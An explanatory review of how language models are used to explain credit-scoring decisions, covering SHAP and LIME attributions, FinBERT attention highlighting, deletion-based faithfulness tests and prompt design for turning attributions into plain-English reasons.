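# Language models as explainers of credit risk assessments: producing the explanations and testing whether they are true

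## Credit decisions, attributions and the language models that explain them

Credit scoring estimates how likely an applicant is to fail to repay a loan, based on what the lender knows about them. Lenders long used simple statistical formulas that an employee could check by hand. Many have since switched to machine-learning models, which usually predict better, but nobody can tell how they work by reading their parameters. To make up for this, researchers have tried using language models, programs that process or write text, to state the reasons for a credit decision in ordinary sentences.

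The sentences usually read well, but it is harder to establish whether they are true, and doing so first requires defining what "true" means here.

### From application to decision

A credit scoring model takes a fixed list of facts about an application and estimates the probability of default, which is the chance that the borrower will not repay as agreed. It does this by fitting patterns in past loans whose outcomes the lender knows. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, used a public dataset of 32,581 consumer loans, of which about 22% had ended in default. Their model had eleven inputs. Six described the applicant: age, income, time in employment, housing situation, length of credit history, and any earlier default on file. The other five described the loan: its amount, purpose, interest rate, size relative to income, and the lender's grade from A to G.

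To turn a probability of default into a decision, the lender has to choose a cut-off. Pratama and Tseng set theirs at 36.2%, the value that best balanced catching defaulters against flagging good borrowers in their training data. An applicant with an estimated risk of 31% would get the loan under that rule but would be refused by a lender with a cut-off of 25%. Every refusal therefore depends on both the score and the cut-off, but almost all the techniques described below deal only with the score.

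People also want different things from an explanation. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019), a case study of loan denials, starts from the refused applicant, who wants to know why they were refused and how to get a loan later. US law requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal or say how to obtain them. Hearing that "person B", who had a similar profile, was also refused does not help this applicant. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) suggest that laypeople may do better with a counterfactual, such as "the mortgage would have been approved if your average debt had been 15% lower".

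The comparison with person B is much more useful to a loan officer. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which describes a software toolkit for explaining AI models, gives a lending example in which the officer makes the final decision and wants to know why the model recommends approval or denial. Seeing how similar past borrowers repaid helps the officer decide whether to follow the recommendation.

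Model validators work independently of the people who built the model and check whether it is sound enough to use. They need what Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call global explanations, which describe how the model behaves across all its cases, while a customer needs a local explanation, which covers a single case. For example, a validator might ask whether a missed payment raises the estimated risk for nearly everybody, which an explanation of one applicant's case can't show.

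*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, tested whether more detailed explanations helped 8,860 UK adults judge credit decisions. Each participant judged five invented decisions, three of them wrong. People who got a plain overview of the data available about the applicant judged 82% of the decisions correctly. People who learned which facts the algorithm had used, and how much each counted, did 3 to 4 percentage points worse, and those who also got the exact decision rule did 7 points worse. In one scenario the algorithm had ignored an income of £280,000, and 51% of the overview group spotted the mistake, against about 31% of those with the decision rule. Yet all the groups with more detail reported more confidence in their ability to challenge a bad decision. The algorithm was simple and the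 explanations were tables, so the effects may differ in size for prose explanations of more complex models, but the results show that a reader's satisfaction is weak evidence that an explanation has helped.

### One applicant in numbers

As an example, an invented applicant applies for credit from a lender that uses logistic regression, the traditional method of credit scoring. A logistic model adds up contributions from the inputs on the log-odds scale. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of zero mean a 50% risk of default, and negative log-odds mean that repayment is more likely than default.

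This model starts from a baseline of −2.0, which corresponds to a risk of 11.9%. Three inputs then move the total.

| Input | Contribution | Running total (log-odds) | Default risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| Debt-to-income ratio | +0.9 | −1.1 | 25.0% |
| Past delinquency (a missed payment) | +0.7 | −0.4 | 40.1% |
| Income | −0.4 | −0.8 | 31.0% |

The three signed contributions are attributions. Each attribution is the amount by which one input pushed this prediction up or down. The applicant's main drivers, the inputs with the largest attributions, are the debt-to-income ratio and the delinquency, and both pushed the prediction up. A correct explanation for this applicant would be that high debt relative to income and a missed payment raised the estimated risk, while income lowered it somewhat.

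The values in the last column of the table depend on the order in which the inputs are added. Debt-to-income comes first and adds 13.1 percentage points. If it came last, it would add 15.6, raising the risk from 15.4% to 31.0%. The order makes no difference on the log-odds scale, because a logistic model simply sums the inputs' contributions on that scale. Most modern scoring models combine their inputs in more complex ways, so the order matters on every scale. Any method that divides a prediction among the inputs has to deal with this dependence on order.

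### SHAP and LIME

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, deals with it by averaging over every possible order. The attributions must add up to the prediction:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the model's output for applicant x, φ₀ is the average output, M is the number of inputs, and each remaining φ is the attribution of one input. The rule for computing them comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it to share out a joint payoff among players:

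φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The result is the average change in the expected output when input i is revealed, taken over all the orders in which the inputs can be revealed one at a time. If the invented applicant's baseline stands for an average borrower, this gives +14.3 percentage points for debt-to-income, +11.1 for the delinquency and −6.4 for income, which together move the output from 11.9% to 31.0%, apart from rounding. Three inputs give only eight sets to consider, but 24 give nearly 17 million, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model.

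For a linear model with independent inputs, the formula simplifies to the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. If the weight on debt-to-income is 0.06 per percentage point, and the applicant's ratio is 35% against an average of 20%, the attribution is 0.06 × 15 = 0.9. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures from zero instead of the average, so the attribution in its logistic model is the weight times the value itself. Both conventions add up to the same score, but they can differ on whether an input raises or lowers risk. If the weight on income is negative and the inputs aren't centred on their averages, measuring from zero makes income appear to lower risk for every applicant, even one who earns far less than most.

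Calculating v(S) also requires choosing which other applicants to draw values from, because a scoring model has no setting for "income unknown" and the software must fill the gap. If it draws an interest rate from all past loans, it may pair a poor grade with a rate that only the safest borrowers get, and so query the model about an application that would never occur. If it draws only from loans of the same grade, grade and interest rate end up sharing the attribution. Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP values are the only attributions that satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this holds only once v(S) is fixed. Two competent analysts can therefore compute different SHAP values for the same applicant without either making a mistake.

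Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME, the older method, in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain any classifier without looking inside it. The software makes many altered copies of the application and runs each through the scoring model. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, using only a handful of inputs and giving more weight to the copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the scoring model is highly non-linear even close to the applicant, there may be no faithful linear approximation. LIME's attributions also need not add up to the score, and the two methods can rank the same model's inputs differently, as Pratama and Tseng found in their own system.

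Both methods feed inputs to the scoring model and record its outputs. They don't use data on whether borrowers repaid, so they can't show why people default. SHAP would divide up the predictions of a model trained on scrambled outcomes just as exactly, even though those predictions would be worthless. In practice, the trouble comes from overlapping inputs. In Pratama and Tseng's main model, an earlier default on file ranked sixteenth of seventeen columns by SHAP value, although it was one of the strongest predictors in their simpler logistic model. Their explanation is that the lender's grade already reflects the borrower's record, so the main model gets that information from the grade. They write that "attribution to a feature is not attribution to a cause." A notice that left out the earlier default could be accurate about the model and still mislead the applicant.

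### Language models that classify and language models that write

The term "language model" covers two different kinds of tool in this field. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviews 60 papers and sorts the models by architecture. Encoder models convert a passage of text into numbers and use those numbers to assign a label. One example is FinBERT, a version of Google's BERT adapted to financial writing, which in its usual form rates a passage as positive, negative or neutral. A lender could use that rating as another input to a scoring model. FinBERT cannot explain its rating in words, so any explanation has to come from a separate method, such as attributing the rating to individual words in the passage.

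Generative models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a set of probabilities for what comes next. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the output can therefore vary even when the input stays the same. Two identical applications might get different explanations. An operator can largely prevent this by having the model always choose the most likely token, but this does not make the explanations more accurate.

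### Three ways to connect a language model to a credit decision

In the most cautious arrangement, the language model only puts another model's attributions into words. Geng and colleagues call this the "translator" role. The scoring model produces a probability, SHAP or a similar method produces the attributions, and both go into the prompt. For the invented applicant, the prompt would contain the 31.0% probability and the three signed contributions. A faithful text has to match those numbers. It should name only the listed inputs, get each direction right, and include the largest contribution. A short program can check much of this, as long as the attributions are sound.

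In Geng and colleagues' other role, the "autonomous explainer", the language model receives the application and the score but no attributions, and has to infer which inputs mattered. A faithful explanation would have to match how the scoring model used its inputs, which the prompt does not show. Suppose a second lender's model ignores income but gives the same applicant the same 31.0%. The prompt would be identical, so the language model could not tell the two lenders apart, and a statement that income helped the applicant would be true for one and false for the other. The language model has to rely on general knowledge about lending, which may be a decent guide to a conventional scoring model but will fail when the scoring model does something unusual. Geng and colleagues tested both roles with GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models copied supplied rankings almost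 perfectly, but agreement was generally low when they had to produce the rankings themselves.

The remaining possibility is to drop the separate scoring model. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models 21 facts about a loan and asked for the probability of full repayment and a brief explanation. The language model is now the scoring model, and its stated reasons are a self-explanation. They are faithful only if they match whatever in the model's computation led to the probability. The prompt asks for the probability before the explanation, and these models write from left to right, so the written reasons cannot have influenced the probability. AlMarri and colleagues therefore treat the reasons as unverified claims to check against SHAP values computed for the language model itself.

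Researchers disagree about how far to trust such claims. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that a language model has no access to the process that generates its outputs, so its explanations are unlikely to be real introspection. The best evidence on the other side comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which found that every tested model's self-explanations helped other models predict its behaviour, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. They therefore seem to contain some information about how the model behaves. But even for the best models, the explanations corrected only about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong, which makes them a poor basis for telling a particular applicant why they were refused credit.

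### Faithful, plausible, and the two places where an explanation can break

The usual terms for how well an explanation matches a model come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can easily have one without the other. Telling the invented applicant that a low income raised the risk would sound reasonable, although income lowered it. If a model relies on a quirk of the data, the faithful explanation will sound absurd. A validator needs to see that explanation, but a system tuned to produce convincing prose will tend to leave it out.

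Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a decision has legal consequences, because people act on it. They also argue against asking human judges whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Measuring how well people perform with the explanation does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to make better decisions with it, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model works.

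They want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so all of them would fail a strict enough test, and it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. Even that is hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the existing tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, so conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

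When a language model translates attributions into text, errors can enter at two steps. First, the attributions may misdescribe the scoring model because the software sampled too little, filled gaps in ways that created impossible applications, or explained the wrong model. Pratama and Tseng's system combines five models, and they computed SHAP values for the combined model because attributions for one component would not describe the model that made the decision. Second, the text may misreport the attributions by reversing the direction of a factor's effect, leaving out a main factor, or adding a reason that isn't in the attributions.

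The two kinds of error can hide each other. Suppose the software gives the invented applicant's income +0.4 when the right figure is −0.4. A language model that copies this faithfully will write that income raised the risk, which is false but will pass any check against the attributions. The model would fail that check, despite writing something true, if it ignored the figure and relied on the common assumption that income lowers risk.

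Pratama and Tseng had trouble with both the attributions and the text explaining them. They averaged SHAP and LIME scores although the two methods ranked the factors differently, so the ranking given to the language model was partly an artefact of the averaging. The language model, Microsoft's small Phi-2, then wrote that three factors raised an applicant's risk when the attributions showed them lowering it. This was a single audited case, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

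Autonomous explainers and self-explanations do not use attributions as an intermediate step. Researchers still compute attributions to check the text against, but a mismatch is hard to interpret because either the text or the attributions may be wrong.

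## Explaining credit assessments made from text with FinBERT

Much of what a lender knows about a borrower comes from text, such as a loan officer's notes on a shop or a company's annual report. A scoring model that takes only numbers can't use this text directly. FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text, can turn it into scores. These scores are harder to explain than those from a model that uses income and debt, because the effect of a word depends on the words around it.

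### What FinBERT computes

At least three separate models are called FinBERT. Araci (2019) presented the earliest in a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. Yang, Uy and Huang (2020) released another at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Liu and colleagues published a third in 2021, and the risk classifier described below is based on it. The three were trained differently, so a result for one may not hold for the others.

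All of them learn in two stages. In the first, pre-training, software hides some words in a passage and adjusts the model's parameters until the model fills the gaps well. This needs a lot of text but no labels. Yang and colleagues used 4.9 billion tokens from company filings, analyst reports and transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. They started some versions from Google's BERT and trained others from scratch with a vocabulary drawn from financial text.

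The second stage, fine-tuning, uses examples that people have labelled. Yang and colleagues added a single layer on top of the model, which converts its internal representation of a sentence into one number z for each class. A function called softmax then turns these numbers into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

If a sentence scores 2.0 for negative, 0.5 for neutral and −1.0 for positive, the probabilities are about 79%, 18% and 4%. On a set of 4,840 sentences from financial news, the best version of FinBERT chose the right class 87.2% of the time, compared with 83.5% for the better of two ordinary BERT models. The journal article on the same model, Huang, Wang and Yang's *FinBERT—A Large Language Model for Extracting Information from Financial Text* (2023), found that its advantage was especially large when there were few labelled training examples.

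The added layer is also why FinBERT gives no written rationale. It outputs only a probability for each class, and fine-tuning doesn't train the model to write sentences. These probabilities aren't credit assessments, since a gloomy sentence may come from a company that always pays its debts. Predicting default requires fine-tuning the model again on the outcomes of real loans.

### Highlighting words and sentences in annual reports

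Tan and Kok (2023), in *Explainable Risk Classification in Financial Reports*, built a system called FinBERT-XRC that labels US companies "risky" or "non-risky" and highlights the text behind each label. Its input is the section of a company's annual report (10-K) in which managers discuss the company's results. The system cuts this section to at most 50 sentences and each sentence to at most 64 tokens.

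FinBERT first converts each sentence into a list of 768 numbers by repeatedly updating each word's representation with information from the other words. Attention weights set how much each of the other words contributes. For its word-level explanation, FinBERT-XRC adds up the attention a word receives from the rest of its sentence and treats the total as the word's importance.

A second network then passes over the sentences in both directions, so that the representation of each one, h_s, also reflects its neighbours. Another attention step gives every sentence a weight:

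u_s = tanh(W h_s + b)

α_s = exp(u_s · U) / Σ exp(u_j · U)

The system learns the parameters W, b and U in training. The weights α_s add up to 1 and are the sentence-level explanation. The system multiplies each sentence's representation by its weight and adds up the results to get a representation of the document, d = Σ α_s h_s, which it passes through a final layer. An output above 0.5 means "risky".

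The corpus-level explanation covers all the reports filed in a year. The software keeps only words with an importance above 1.1 in sentences with a weight above 0.025, counts them, and draws a word cloud in which frequent words appear larger. Tan and Kok chose the thresholds that gave the most meaningful clouds, and they acknowledge that this choice is subjective.

Tan and Kok trained FinBERT-XRC on five years of reports at a time and tested it on about 1,000 reports from the following year, for each test year from 2008 to 2013. It had F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.84. The F1 score combines the share of "risky" labels that are correct with the share of risky companies found. On average, FinBERT-XRC scored 12 points above XRR, an earlier explainable system, and 28 points above a logistic regression on word frequencies. Tan and Kok followed XRR in using only the top and bottom of five risk groups,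 which made the task easier because it left out every company in between.

More importantly for credit, "risky" here means that the company's share price was volatile between the sixth and the 252nd trading day after the filing, after adjusting for general market movements. It doesn't measure default. A company whose share price rises sharply can also count as risky, a weakness Tan and Kok point out. A lender therefore can't treat the highlighted passages as reasons why a company might fail to repay.

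The examples in the paper are also less convincing than the F1 scores. For one risky company, Tan and Kok print the five sentences with the largest weights. The first four each have a weight of 0.05715 and the fifth has 0.05714, so the ranking depends on differences too small to matter. Some of these sentences report losses and falling sales, but the second says only that revenue comes from fees under contracts with scanning facilities. The most prominent word in the word cloud for 2001 is "AMCON", the name of a company whose shares fell from $60 to $20. A company's name doesn't explain what made it risky, though Tan and Kok take its prominence as confirmation.

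### Are attention weights explanations?

Tan and Kok argue that attention weights have an advantage over LIME and SHAP because they come directly from the model's parameters and need no approximation. They cite Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), a reply to Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation*. The weights are part of the model's calculation, but researchers disagree over whether a large weight means that the word or sentence determined the output.

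FinBERT-XRC's own equations give a reason for doubt. Its last layer is linear, so apart from a constant the score is

Σ α_s (w · h_s)

where w is the layer's list of weights. The direct contribution of a sentence is therefore its attention weight multiplied by a second factor, w · h_s, which the explanation leaves out. Suppose two sentences each have a weight of 0.3, and the second factor is +2 for one and −2 for the other. The first adds 0.6 to the score and the second takes away 0.6, but the highlighting would show them as equally important and give no hint that they point in opposite directions. An applicant or loan officer usually needs the direction above all.

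Even the full product would not show which sentence mattered, because h_s already contains information from neighbouring sentences before the system applies the sentence weights. The influence of a heavily weighted sentence may come from the one before it. Attention weights are a reasonable place to start looking for what influenced the model, but showing that a passage did influence it requires changing the text.

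### Testing the highlights by deletion

The usual way to do this is to delete the highlighted words and run the model again. If they mattered, the prediction should move. The size of the fall is called comprehensiveness:

comprehensiveness = f(whole text) − f(text without the highlighted words)

The opposite test keeps only the highlighted words and checks whether the prediction holds:

sufficiency = f(whole text) − f(highlighted words alone)

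A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency close to zero. As an invented example, take a loan officer's note that reads "The shop is busy, but the owner missed two card payments last year." A model fine-tuned to predict default gives these results:

| Text given to the model | Estimated risk of default |
|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 0.62 |
| Without "missed two card payments" | 0.25 |
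| Only "missed two card payments" | 0.57 |
| Without "The shop is busy" | 0.66 |

Highlighting the missed payments gives a comprehensiveness of 0.37 and a sufficiency of 0.05, both good scores. Highlighting the busy shop gives a comprehensiveness of −0.04, which means those words slightly lowered the estimated risk and can't be the reason it was high. A careful tester would also delete four words at random, several times, to see how far the estimate moves when nothing important is missing.

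The tests can mislead in two ways. First, if the note also said that the owner's credit rating had fallen because of late payments, deleting the first mention might not change the model's output, even though the model relied on the information. Second, the shortened sentence, "The shop is busy, but the owner last year", is ungrammatical. The training data may not have included anything like it, so the broken grammar could cause part of the change in output. Tan and Kok make the same criticism of LIME and SHAP, which also alter the input.

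Tan and Kok (2025) nevertheless used deletion to evaluate their next system, TinyXRA, in *Explainable AI for Comprehensive Risk Assessment for Financial Reports*. Like FinBERT-XRC, TinyXRA applies attention first to words and then to sentences, but it uses a smaller version of BERT that fits on a consumer graphics card. They removed increasing percentages of the most heavily attended words and sentences and measured how much the system's predictions worsened. This tested the explanations themselves, which was never done for FinBERT-XRC. TinyXRA sorts companies into four risk levels, and its accuracy test is also broader, with seven test years from a dataset covering 2013 to 2024.

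Besides volatility, TinyXRA also uses three other measures of risk: skewness (how lopsided a share's returns are), kurtosis (how often extreme returns occur) and the Sortino ratio (which compares returns with downward movements only). These are closer to a lender's concerns than volatility is, but they still describe shareholders' returns, and a company's shares can do badly for years while it pays its loans on time.

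### Predicting default from loan officers' notes

*Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Edinburgh, uses data on actual defaults. The data cover 2,460 short-term loans that a Chinese bank made to small businesses in 2008 and 2009, of which 60 defaulted. A loan officer had written an assessment of each borrower. In February 2023 the researchers gave each assessment to ChatGPT and asked it to list the factors supporting repayment and the factors that could lead to default. They then trained scoring models on 18 conventional variables, either alone or with the loan officer's text or ChatGPT's. They used a multilingual BERT instead of FinBERT because the texts were in Chinese, but the method is the same.

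| Inputs | AUC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional variables only | 0.616 | 0.086 |
| With the loan officer's text | 0.667 | 0.203 |
| With ChatGPT's version | 0.710 | 0.099 |

AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Both texts improved AUC, and ChatGPT's improved it more. The precision-recall figure depends more on whether the borrowers ranked as riskiest actually default, and on that measure the loan officers' text was about twice as good. Wu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT softened the language about the worst borrowers. Their profit estimates fit this, since the model with the officers' text earned more while the bank rejected fewer than about 70 of the 738 borrowers in the test set. The model with ChatGPT's text had its largest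 advantage when the bank rejected about half of the borrowers, which few lenders would want to do.

All of these differences are uncertain because the test set contained only about 18 defaulters. Wu and colleagues report intervals of roughly ±0.002 around each AUC, but these are for the average of 5,000 resampled estimates. The individual estimates must have varied by something like 0.08, about twice the gap between the two kinds of text. The AUC also varied with the choice of language model. Compared with the officers' original notes, GPT-4's version raised the AUC to 0.718, while text from two Chinese models, ChatGLM2 and Baichuan2, lowered it to 0.633.

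Wu and colleagues used LIME, which deletes random words from a text, to find out which words drove the predictions. In the loan officers' notes, all fifteen of the most influential words lowered the predicted risk, among them "honest", "business" and "repay". In ChatGPT's texts, most of the top fifteen raised it, including "repay" and "loan", which had lowered it in the officers' notes. Whole phrases show why: officers tended to write about a "strong willingness" to repay, while ChatGPT wrote about things that might affect the borrower's "ability to repay the loan". A list of highlighted words would be a poor explanation for an applicant, since the effect of "repay" depends on the phrase around it. Some influential words, such as "his", had no obvious meaning for credit.

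The 250 cases behind these lists were also unrepresentative. Wu and colleagues picked borrowers whose risk was unclear from the conventional variables and for whom adding the text had improved the prediction most. The lists therefore show what the model used when the text helped, and a validator would also want to know what it used when the text made the prediction worse.

ChatGPT's rewriting is another step where an explanation can go wrong. In the example that Wu and colleagues print, ChatGPT attributes "a stable social status and some resources" to a borrower who later defaulted, but neither appears in the printed extract from the officer's assessment. If the scoring model gave weight to that phrase, LIME could correctly report it, and the lender would have a faithful account of a decision based on something nobody had observed. *Prompting is All You Need* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2025),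 a later paper by the same team, extends the work to other kinds of text and examines what each kind contributes to the predictions.

### Shapley values with financial expertise built in

Deleting words at random often produces nonsense, which can be remedied by having someone who knows finance choose the changes. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) compute Shapley values, the quantities behind SHAP, for whole phrases, replacing each phrase with a neutral one chosen by hand. They gave Araci's FinBERT a sentence about a company reporting strong earnings for the quarter. Its sentiment score, the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative", was 0.94. The neutral version, about a financial statement for the year, scored −0.04. Of the 0.98 difference, 0.95 was attributed to "strong", 0.05 to "earnings" and −0.02 to the reference to the quarter. When they replaced "strong"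 with "stable", only 0.57 was attributed to "stable", and the value for "earnings" rose to 0.34, because "stable" is good news only if the reader knows what is stable.

Chen and Guo also listed rules that a financial analyst would expect attributions to follow, and proved that their method obeys most of them. For example, if replacing a neutral phrase with "strong" never lowers the model's score, whatever the rest of the sentence, then "strong" can't receive a negative attribution. The rules take the model's behaviour as given, so they don't guarantee that it makes financial sense. Chen and Guo show this with a different classifier, which gave an AI-driven hedge fund a 64% probability of being in the technology sector and only a 14% probability of being in finance. They used the attributions to trace the mistake to the phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning".

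For longer documents, Chen and Guo asked GPT-5.2 to rate the risk described in companies' annual reports from 0 to 10, and divided the rating among the headings of the risk section. Silicon Valley Bank's report for 2022, the year before it collapsed, got 10.0. Credit risk accounted for 4.04 of this and market and liquidity risk for 2.75. There are good reasons to doubt Chen and Guo's view that this result is consistent with the collapse. Wells Fargo, which didn't collapse, also got 10.0 for its 2024 report. Credit risk received the largest share of Silicon Valley Bank's rating, though Chen and Guo themselves attribute the collapse to rising interest rates and a run on deposits. GPT-5.2 also came out years after the collapse and may have drawn on knowledge of it.

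They measured faithfulness by deletion. For three companies, they removed the headings with the largest attributions and recorded how much the rating changed, then did the same with the smallest. Removing the first group had a much larger effect. This is encouraging, but the test is not very independent of the method, because Shapley values are themselves averages of the effects of removing things. Since GPT-5.2 can give different ratings for the same text, they also repeated the calculation 30 times. For Silicon Valley Bank, the two headings with the largest attributions kept their rank every time, while the middle three, which had nearly equal attributions, often changed places.

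### From internal concepts to written reasons

All the methods so far leave the reader with a list of words, sentences or headings. *Sparse Reasoning Chains* (2025) describes a way to get from a language model's internal states to a written explanation. Those states are long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely has a meaning of its own. *Sparse Reasoning Chains* therefore uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list in a form that is easier to interpret. As *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) explains, an autoencoder converts its input x into a new representation z and then tries to rebuild x from it. The sparse version also pays a penalty for every part of z that is active. In a common form, training minimises

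‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt input, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Usually z is longer than x, but almost all of it is zero for any given passage. Researchers can then look at the few active entries one by one and try to work out what each stands for. In an earnings call, one might be active whenever executives talk about refinancing debt.

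A generative model then turns the active concepts into a narrative that cites evidence from the call. In tests on a large set of earnings calls, these explanations were more faithful than self-explanations and easier to follow than the raw concepts. The abstract gives neither the measure of faithfulness nor the size of the difference, so the claim is hard to judge. A deletion test would suit this method well. Researchers could switch off the refinancing concept inside the model and see whether the risk assessment changes. This would not check the narrative, though, and the generative model could still omit a concept or reverse its direction, as Phi-2 did with the attributions in Pratama and Tseng's system.

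## Prompting a language model to explain a scoring model's decision

When a scoring model works from numbers instead of text, software can give each input a signed attribution, and a lender can ask a language model to turn the list of attributions into sentences. Much of the work is preparing this list before writing the prompt, because a badly prepared list can make a true explanation almost impossible.

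### Preparing the attributions

Most scoring models accept only numbers, so software replaces an entry such as home ownership with several columns of ones and zeros, a step called one-hot encoding. Geng and colleagues split home ownership into four columns: mortgage, own, rent and others. SHAP gives each column its own attribution, even a column that holds a zero. For a tenant, the "rent" column might add 3 percentage points of risk and the zero in the "own" column another 2. It would be unhelpful to tell applicants that they were refused partly for renting and partly for not owning, so Geng and colleagues added up the attributions for each input's columns and kept one total, which here would be 5 points.

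Inputs with different names can also carry nearly the same information. Geng and colleagues' data include both a lowest and a highest FICO score (the most common US credit score), which are 680 and 684 for one borrower in their paper. These two scores rank first and second in the paper's sample ranking. If a lender passed along the top four drivers, two of them would convey nearly the same fact unless someone merged them.

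How many drivers to include is a matter of judgement. Pratama and Tseng gave the language model four, and Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, gave it three. A short list keeps the text readable and gives the language model less to get wrong. But both teams chose the largest attributions regardless of sign, which can leave out the reasons for a refusal. In a set of school records that Van den Bulck and colleagues also used, the predictive model had flagged every sampled student as likely to fail, yet for 33% of them the three largest attributions all pointed towards passing. With nothing in the list to justify the prediction, two of the language models presented good points as risks. A lender can avoid this by always including the largest attributions that raised the risk, then adding any large one that lowered it.

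Each driver also needs a direction, which is clearer in words such as "raised the risk" than as a plus or minus sign. A minus sign means lower risk in a model that predicts default but higher risk in one that predicts creditworthiness.

Including the applicant's own value in the prompt makes the explanation more specific, but only if the prompt also gives a value to compare it with. Van den Bulck and colleagues supplied the averages among accepted applicants, which let Claude Sonnet 4.6 tell one person that 48 months was a long repayment period compared with an average of about 18. The comparison group should be the same group the attributions are measured against. Suppose all applicants earn $55,000 on average, accepted applicants earn $65,000, and this applicant earns $60,000. SHAP values measured against all applicants would probably show income lowering the risk, while the average for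 accepted applicants in the prompt would make the same income look low.

A prompt is better without facts that the scoring model never used. Van den Bulck and colleagues tried prompts with and without attributes such as sex, age and health, and always told the language model that the scoring model had not used them. GPT-4o mini still told some students that their poor health affected their predicted result. Removing these attributes from the prompt almost eliminated such remarks, but mistakes about the other inputs remained.

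### A prompt for the invented applicant

The invented applicant has an estimated risk of 31.0% and applies to the lender that refuses anyone above 25%. The prompt below uses the SHAP values in percentage points. The income figures are also invented.

```
TASK
Explain to a loan applicant why a scoring model gave the
estimate below. Use plain English.

DECISION
Refused. Estimated risk of default: 31.0%.
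The lender refuses applications above 25.0%.
Estimate for an average borrower: 11.9%.

The applicant's debt-to-income ratio had the largest effect. It was 35%, compared with an average of 20%, and raised the estimate by 14.3 points. The applicant's one missed payment on file, when most borrowers have none, raised the estimate by 11.1 points. The applicant's annual income of $68,000, compared with an average of $55,000, lowered it by 6.4 points.

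RULES
- Mention all three factors, in this order.
- Keep each direction as listed, even if it seems surprising.
- Use only the facts above. Do not guess at causes or at the
  applicant's circumstances, and do not give advice.

OUTPUT
JSON with two fields:
"factors": the name and direction of each factor
"explanation": one paragraph of at most 80 words
```

A good reply would explain that debt payments of 35% of income raised the estimate most, a missed payment raised it further, and an above-average income lowered it somewhat.

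The rule against outside facts is needed because attributions don't show why the applicant has so much debt, and a language model can easily supply a reason. Because JSON is a standard format that programs can read, a short script can compare the names and directions in the first field with the attributions before anyone sees the text. Checking only that list isn't enough, because the paragraph below it could still contradict it. Pratama and Tseng also banned numerals to keep their text readable, which prevents wrong numbers but leaves a checker with less to compare.

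Giving the language model a single list of factors also seems wise. Pratama and Tseng's prompt contained the top four drivers, the applicant's whole profile, the five inputs that mattered most across all applicants, and the three to which the scoring model was most sensitive. Phi-2 therefore had to reconcile several overlapping lists, which may have contributed to the reversed directions in its text.

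The last setting is the temperature. The software divides each possible token's score by the temperature before softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so a lower temperature makes the choice of token less random. Suppose the language model is about to write "raised" or "lowered" and scores them 2.0 and 1.0. At a temperature of 1 it will write "lowered" 27% of the time, and at 0.5, 12% of the time. At zero, the software takes the token with the highest score, so "lowered" never appears. Researchers in this field nearly always choose zero because it makes a text easier to reproduce and audit, though the model would repeat a wrong word just as reliably.

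### From GPT-4 stories to a writer and a grader

Early prompts gave the language model much more freedom. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a table with the value and SHAP value of every input. The prompt told it to focus on the largest SHAP values and write a plausible, fluent story, in at most eight sentences, about why the model could have made its prediction. This wording encourages speculation. In the paper's example of a loan refusal, GPT-4 wrote that the applicant lived in their own house, although the table lists the housing as rented.

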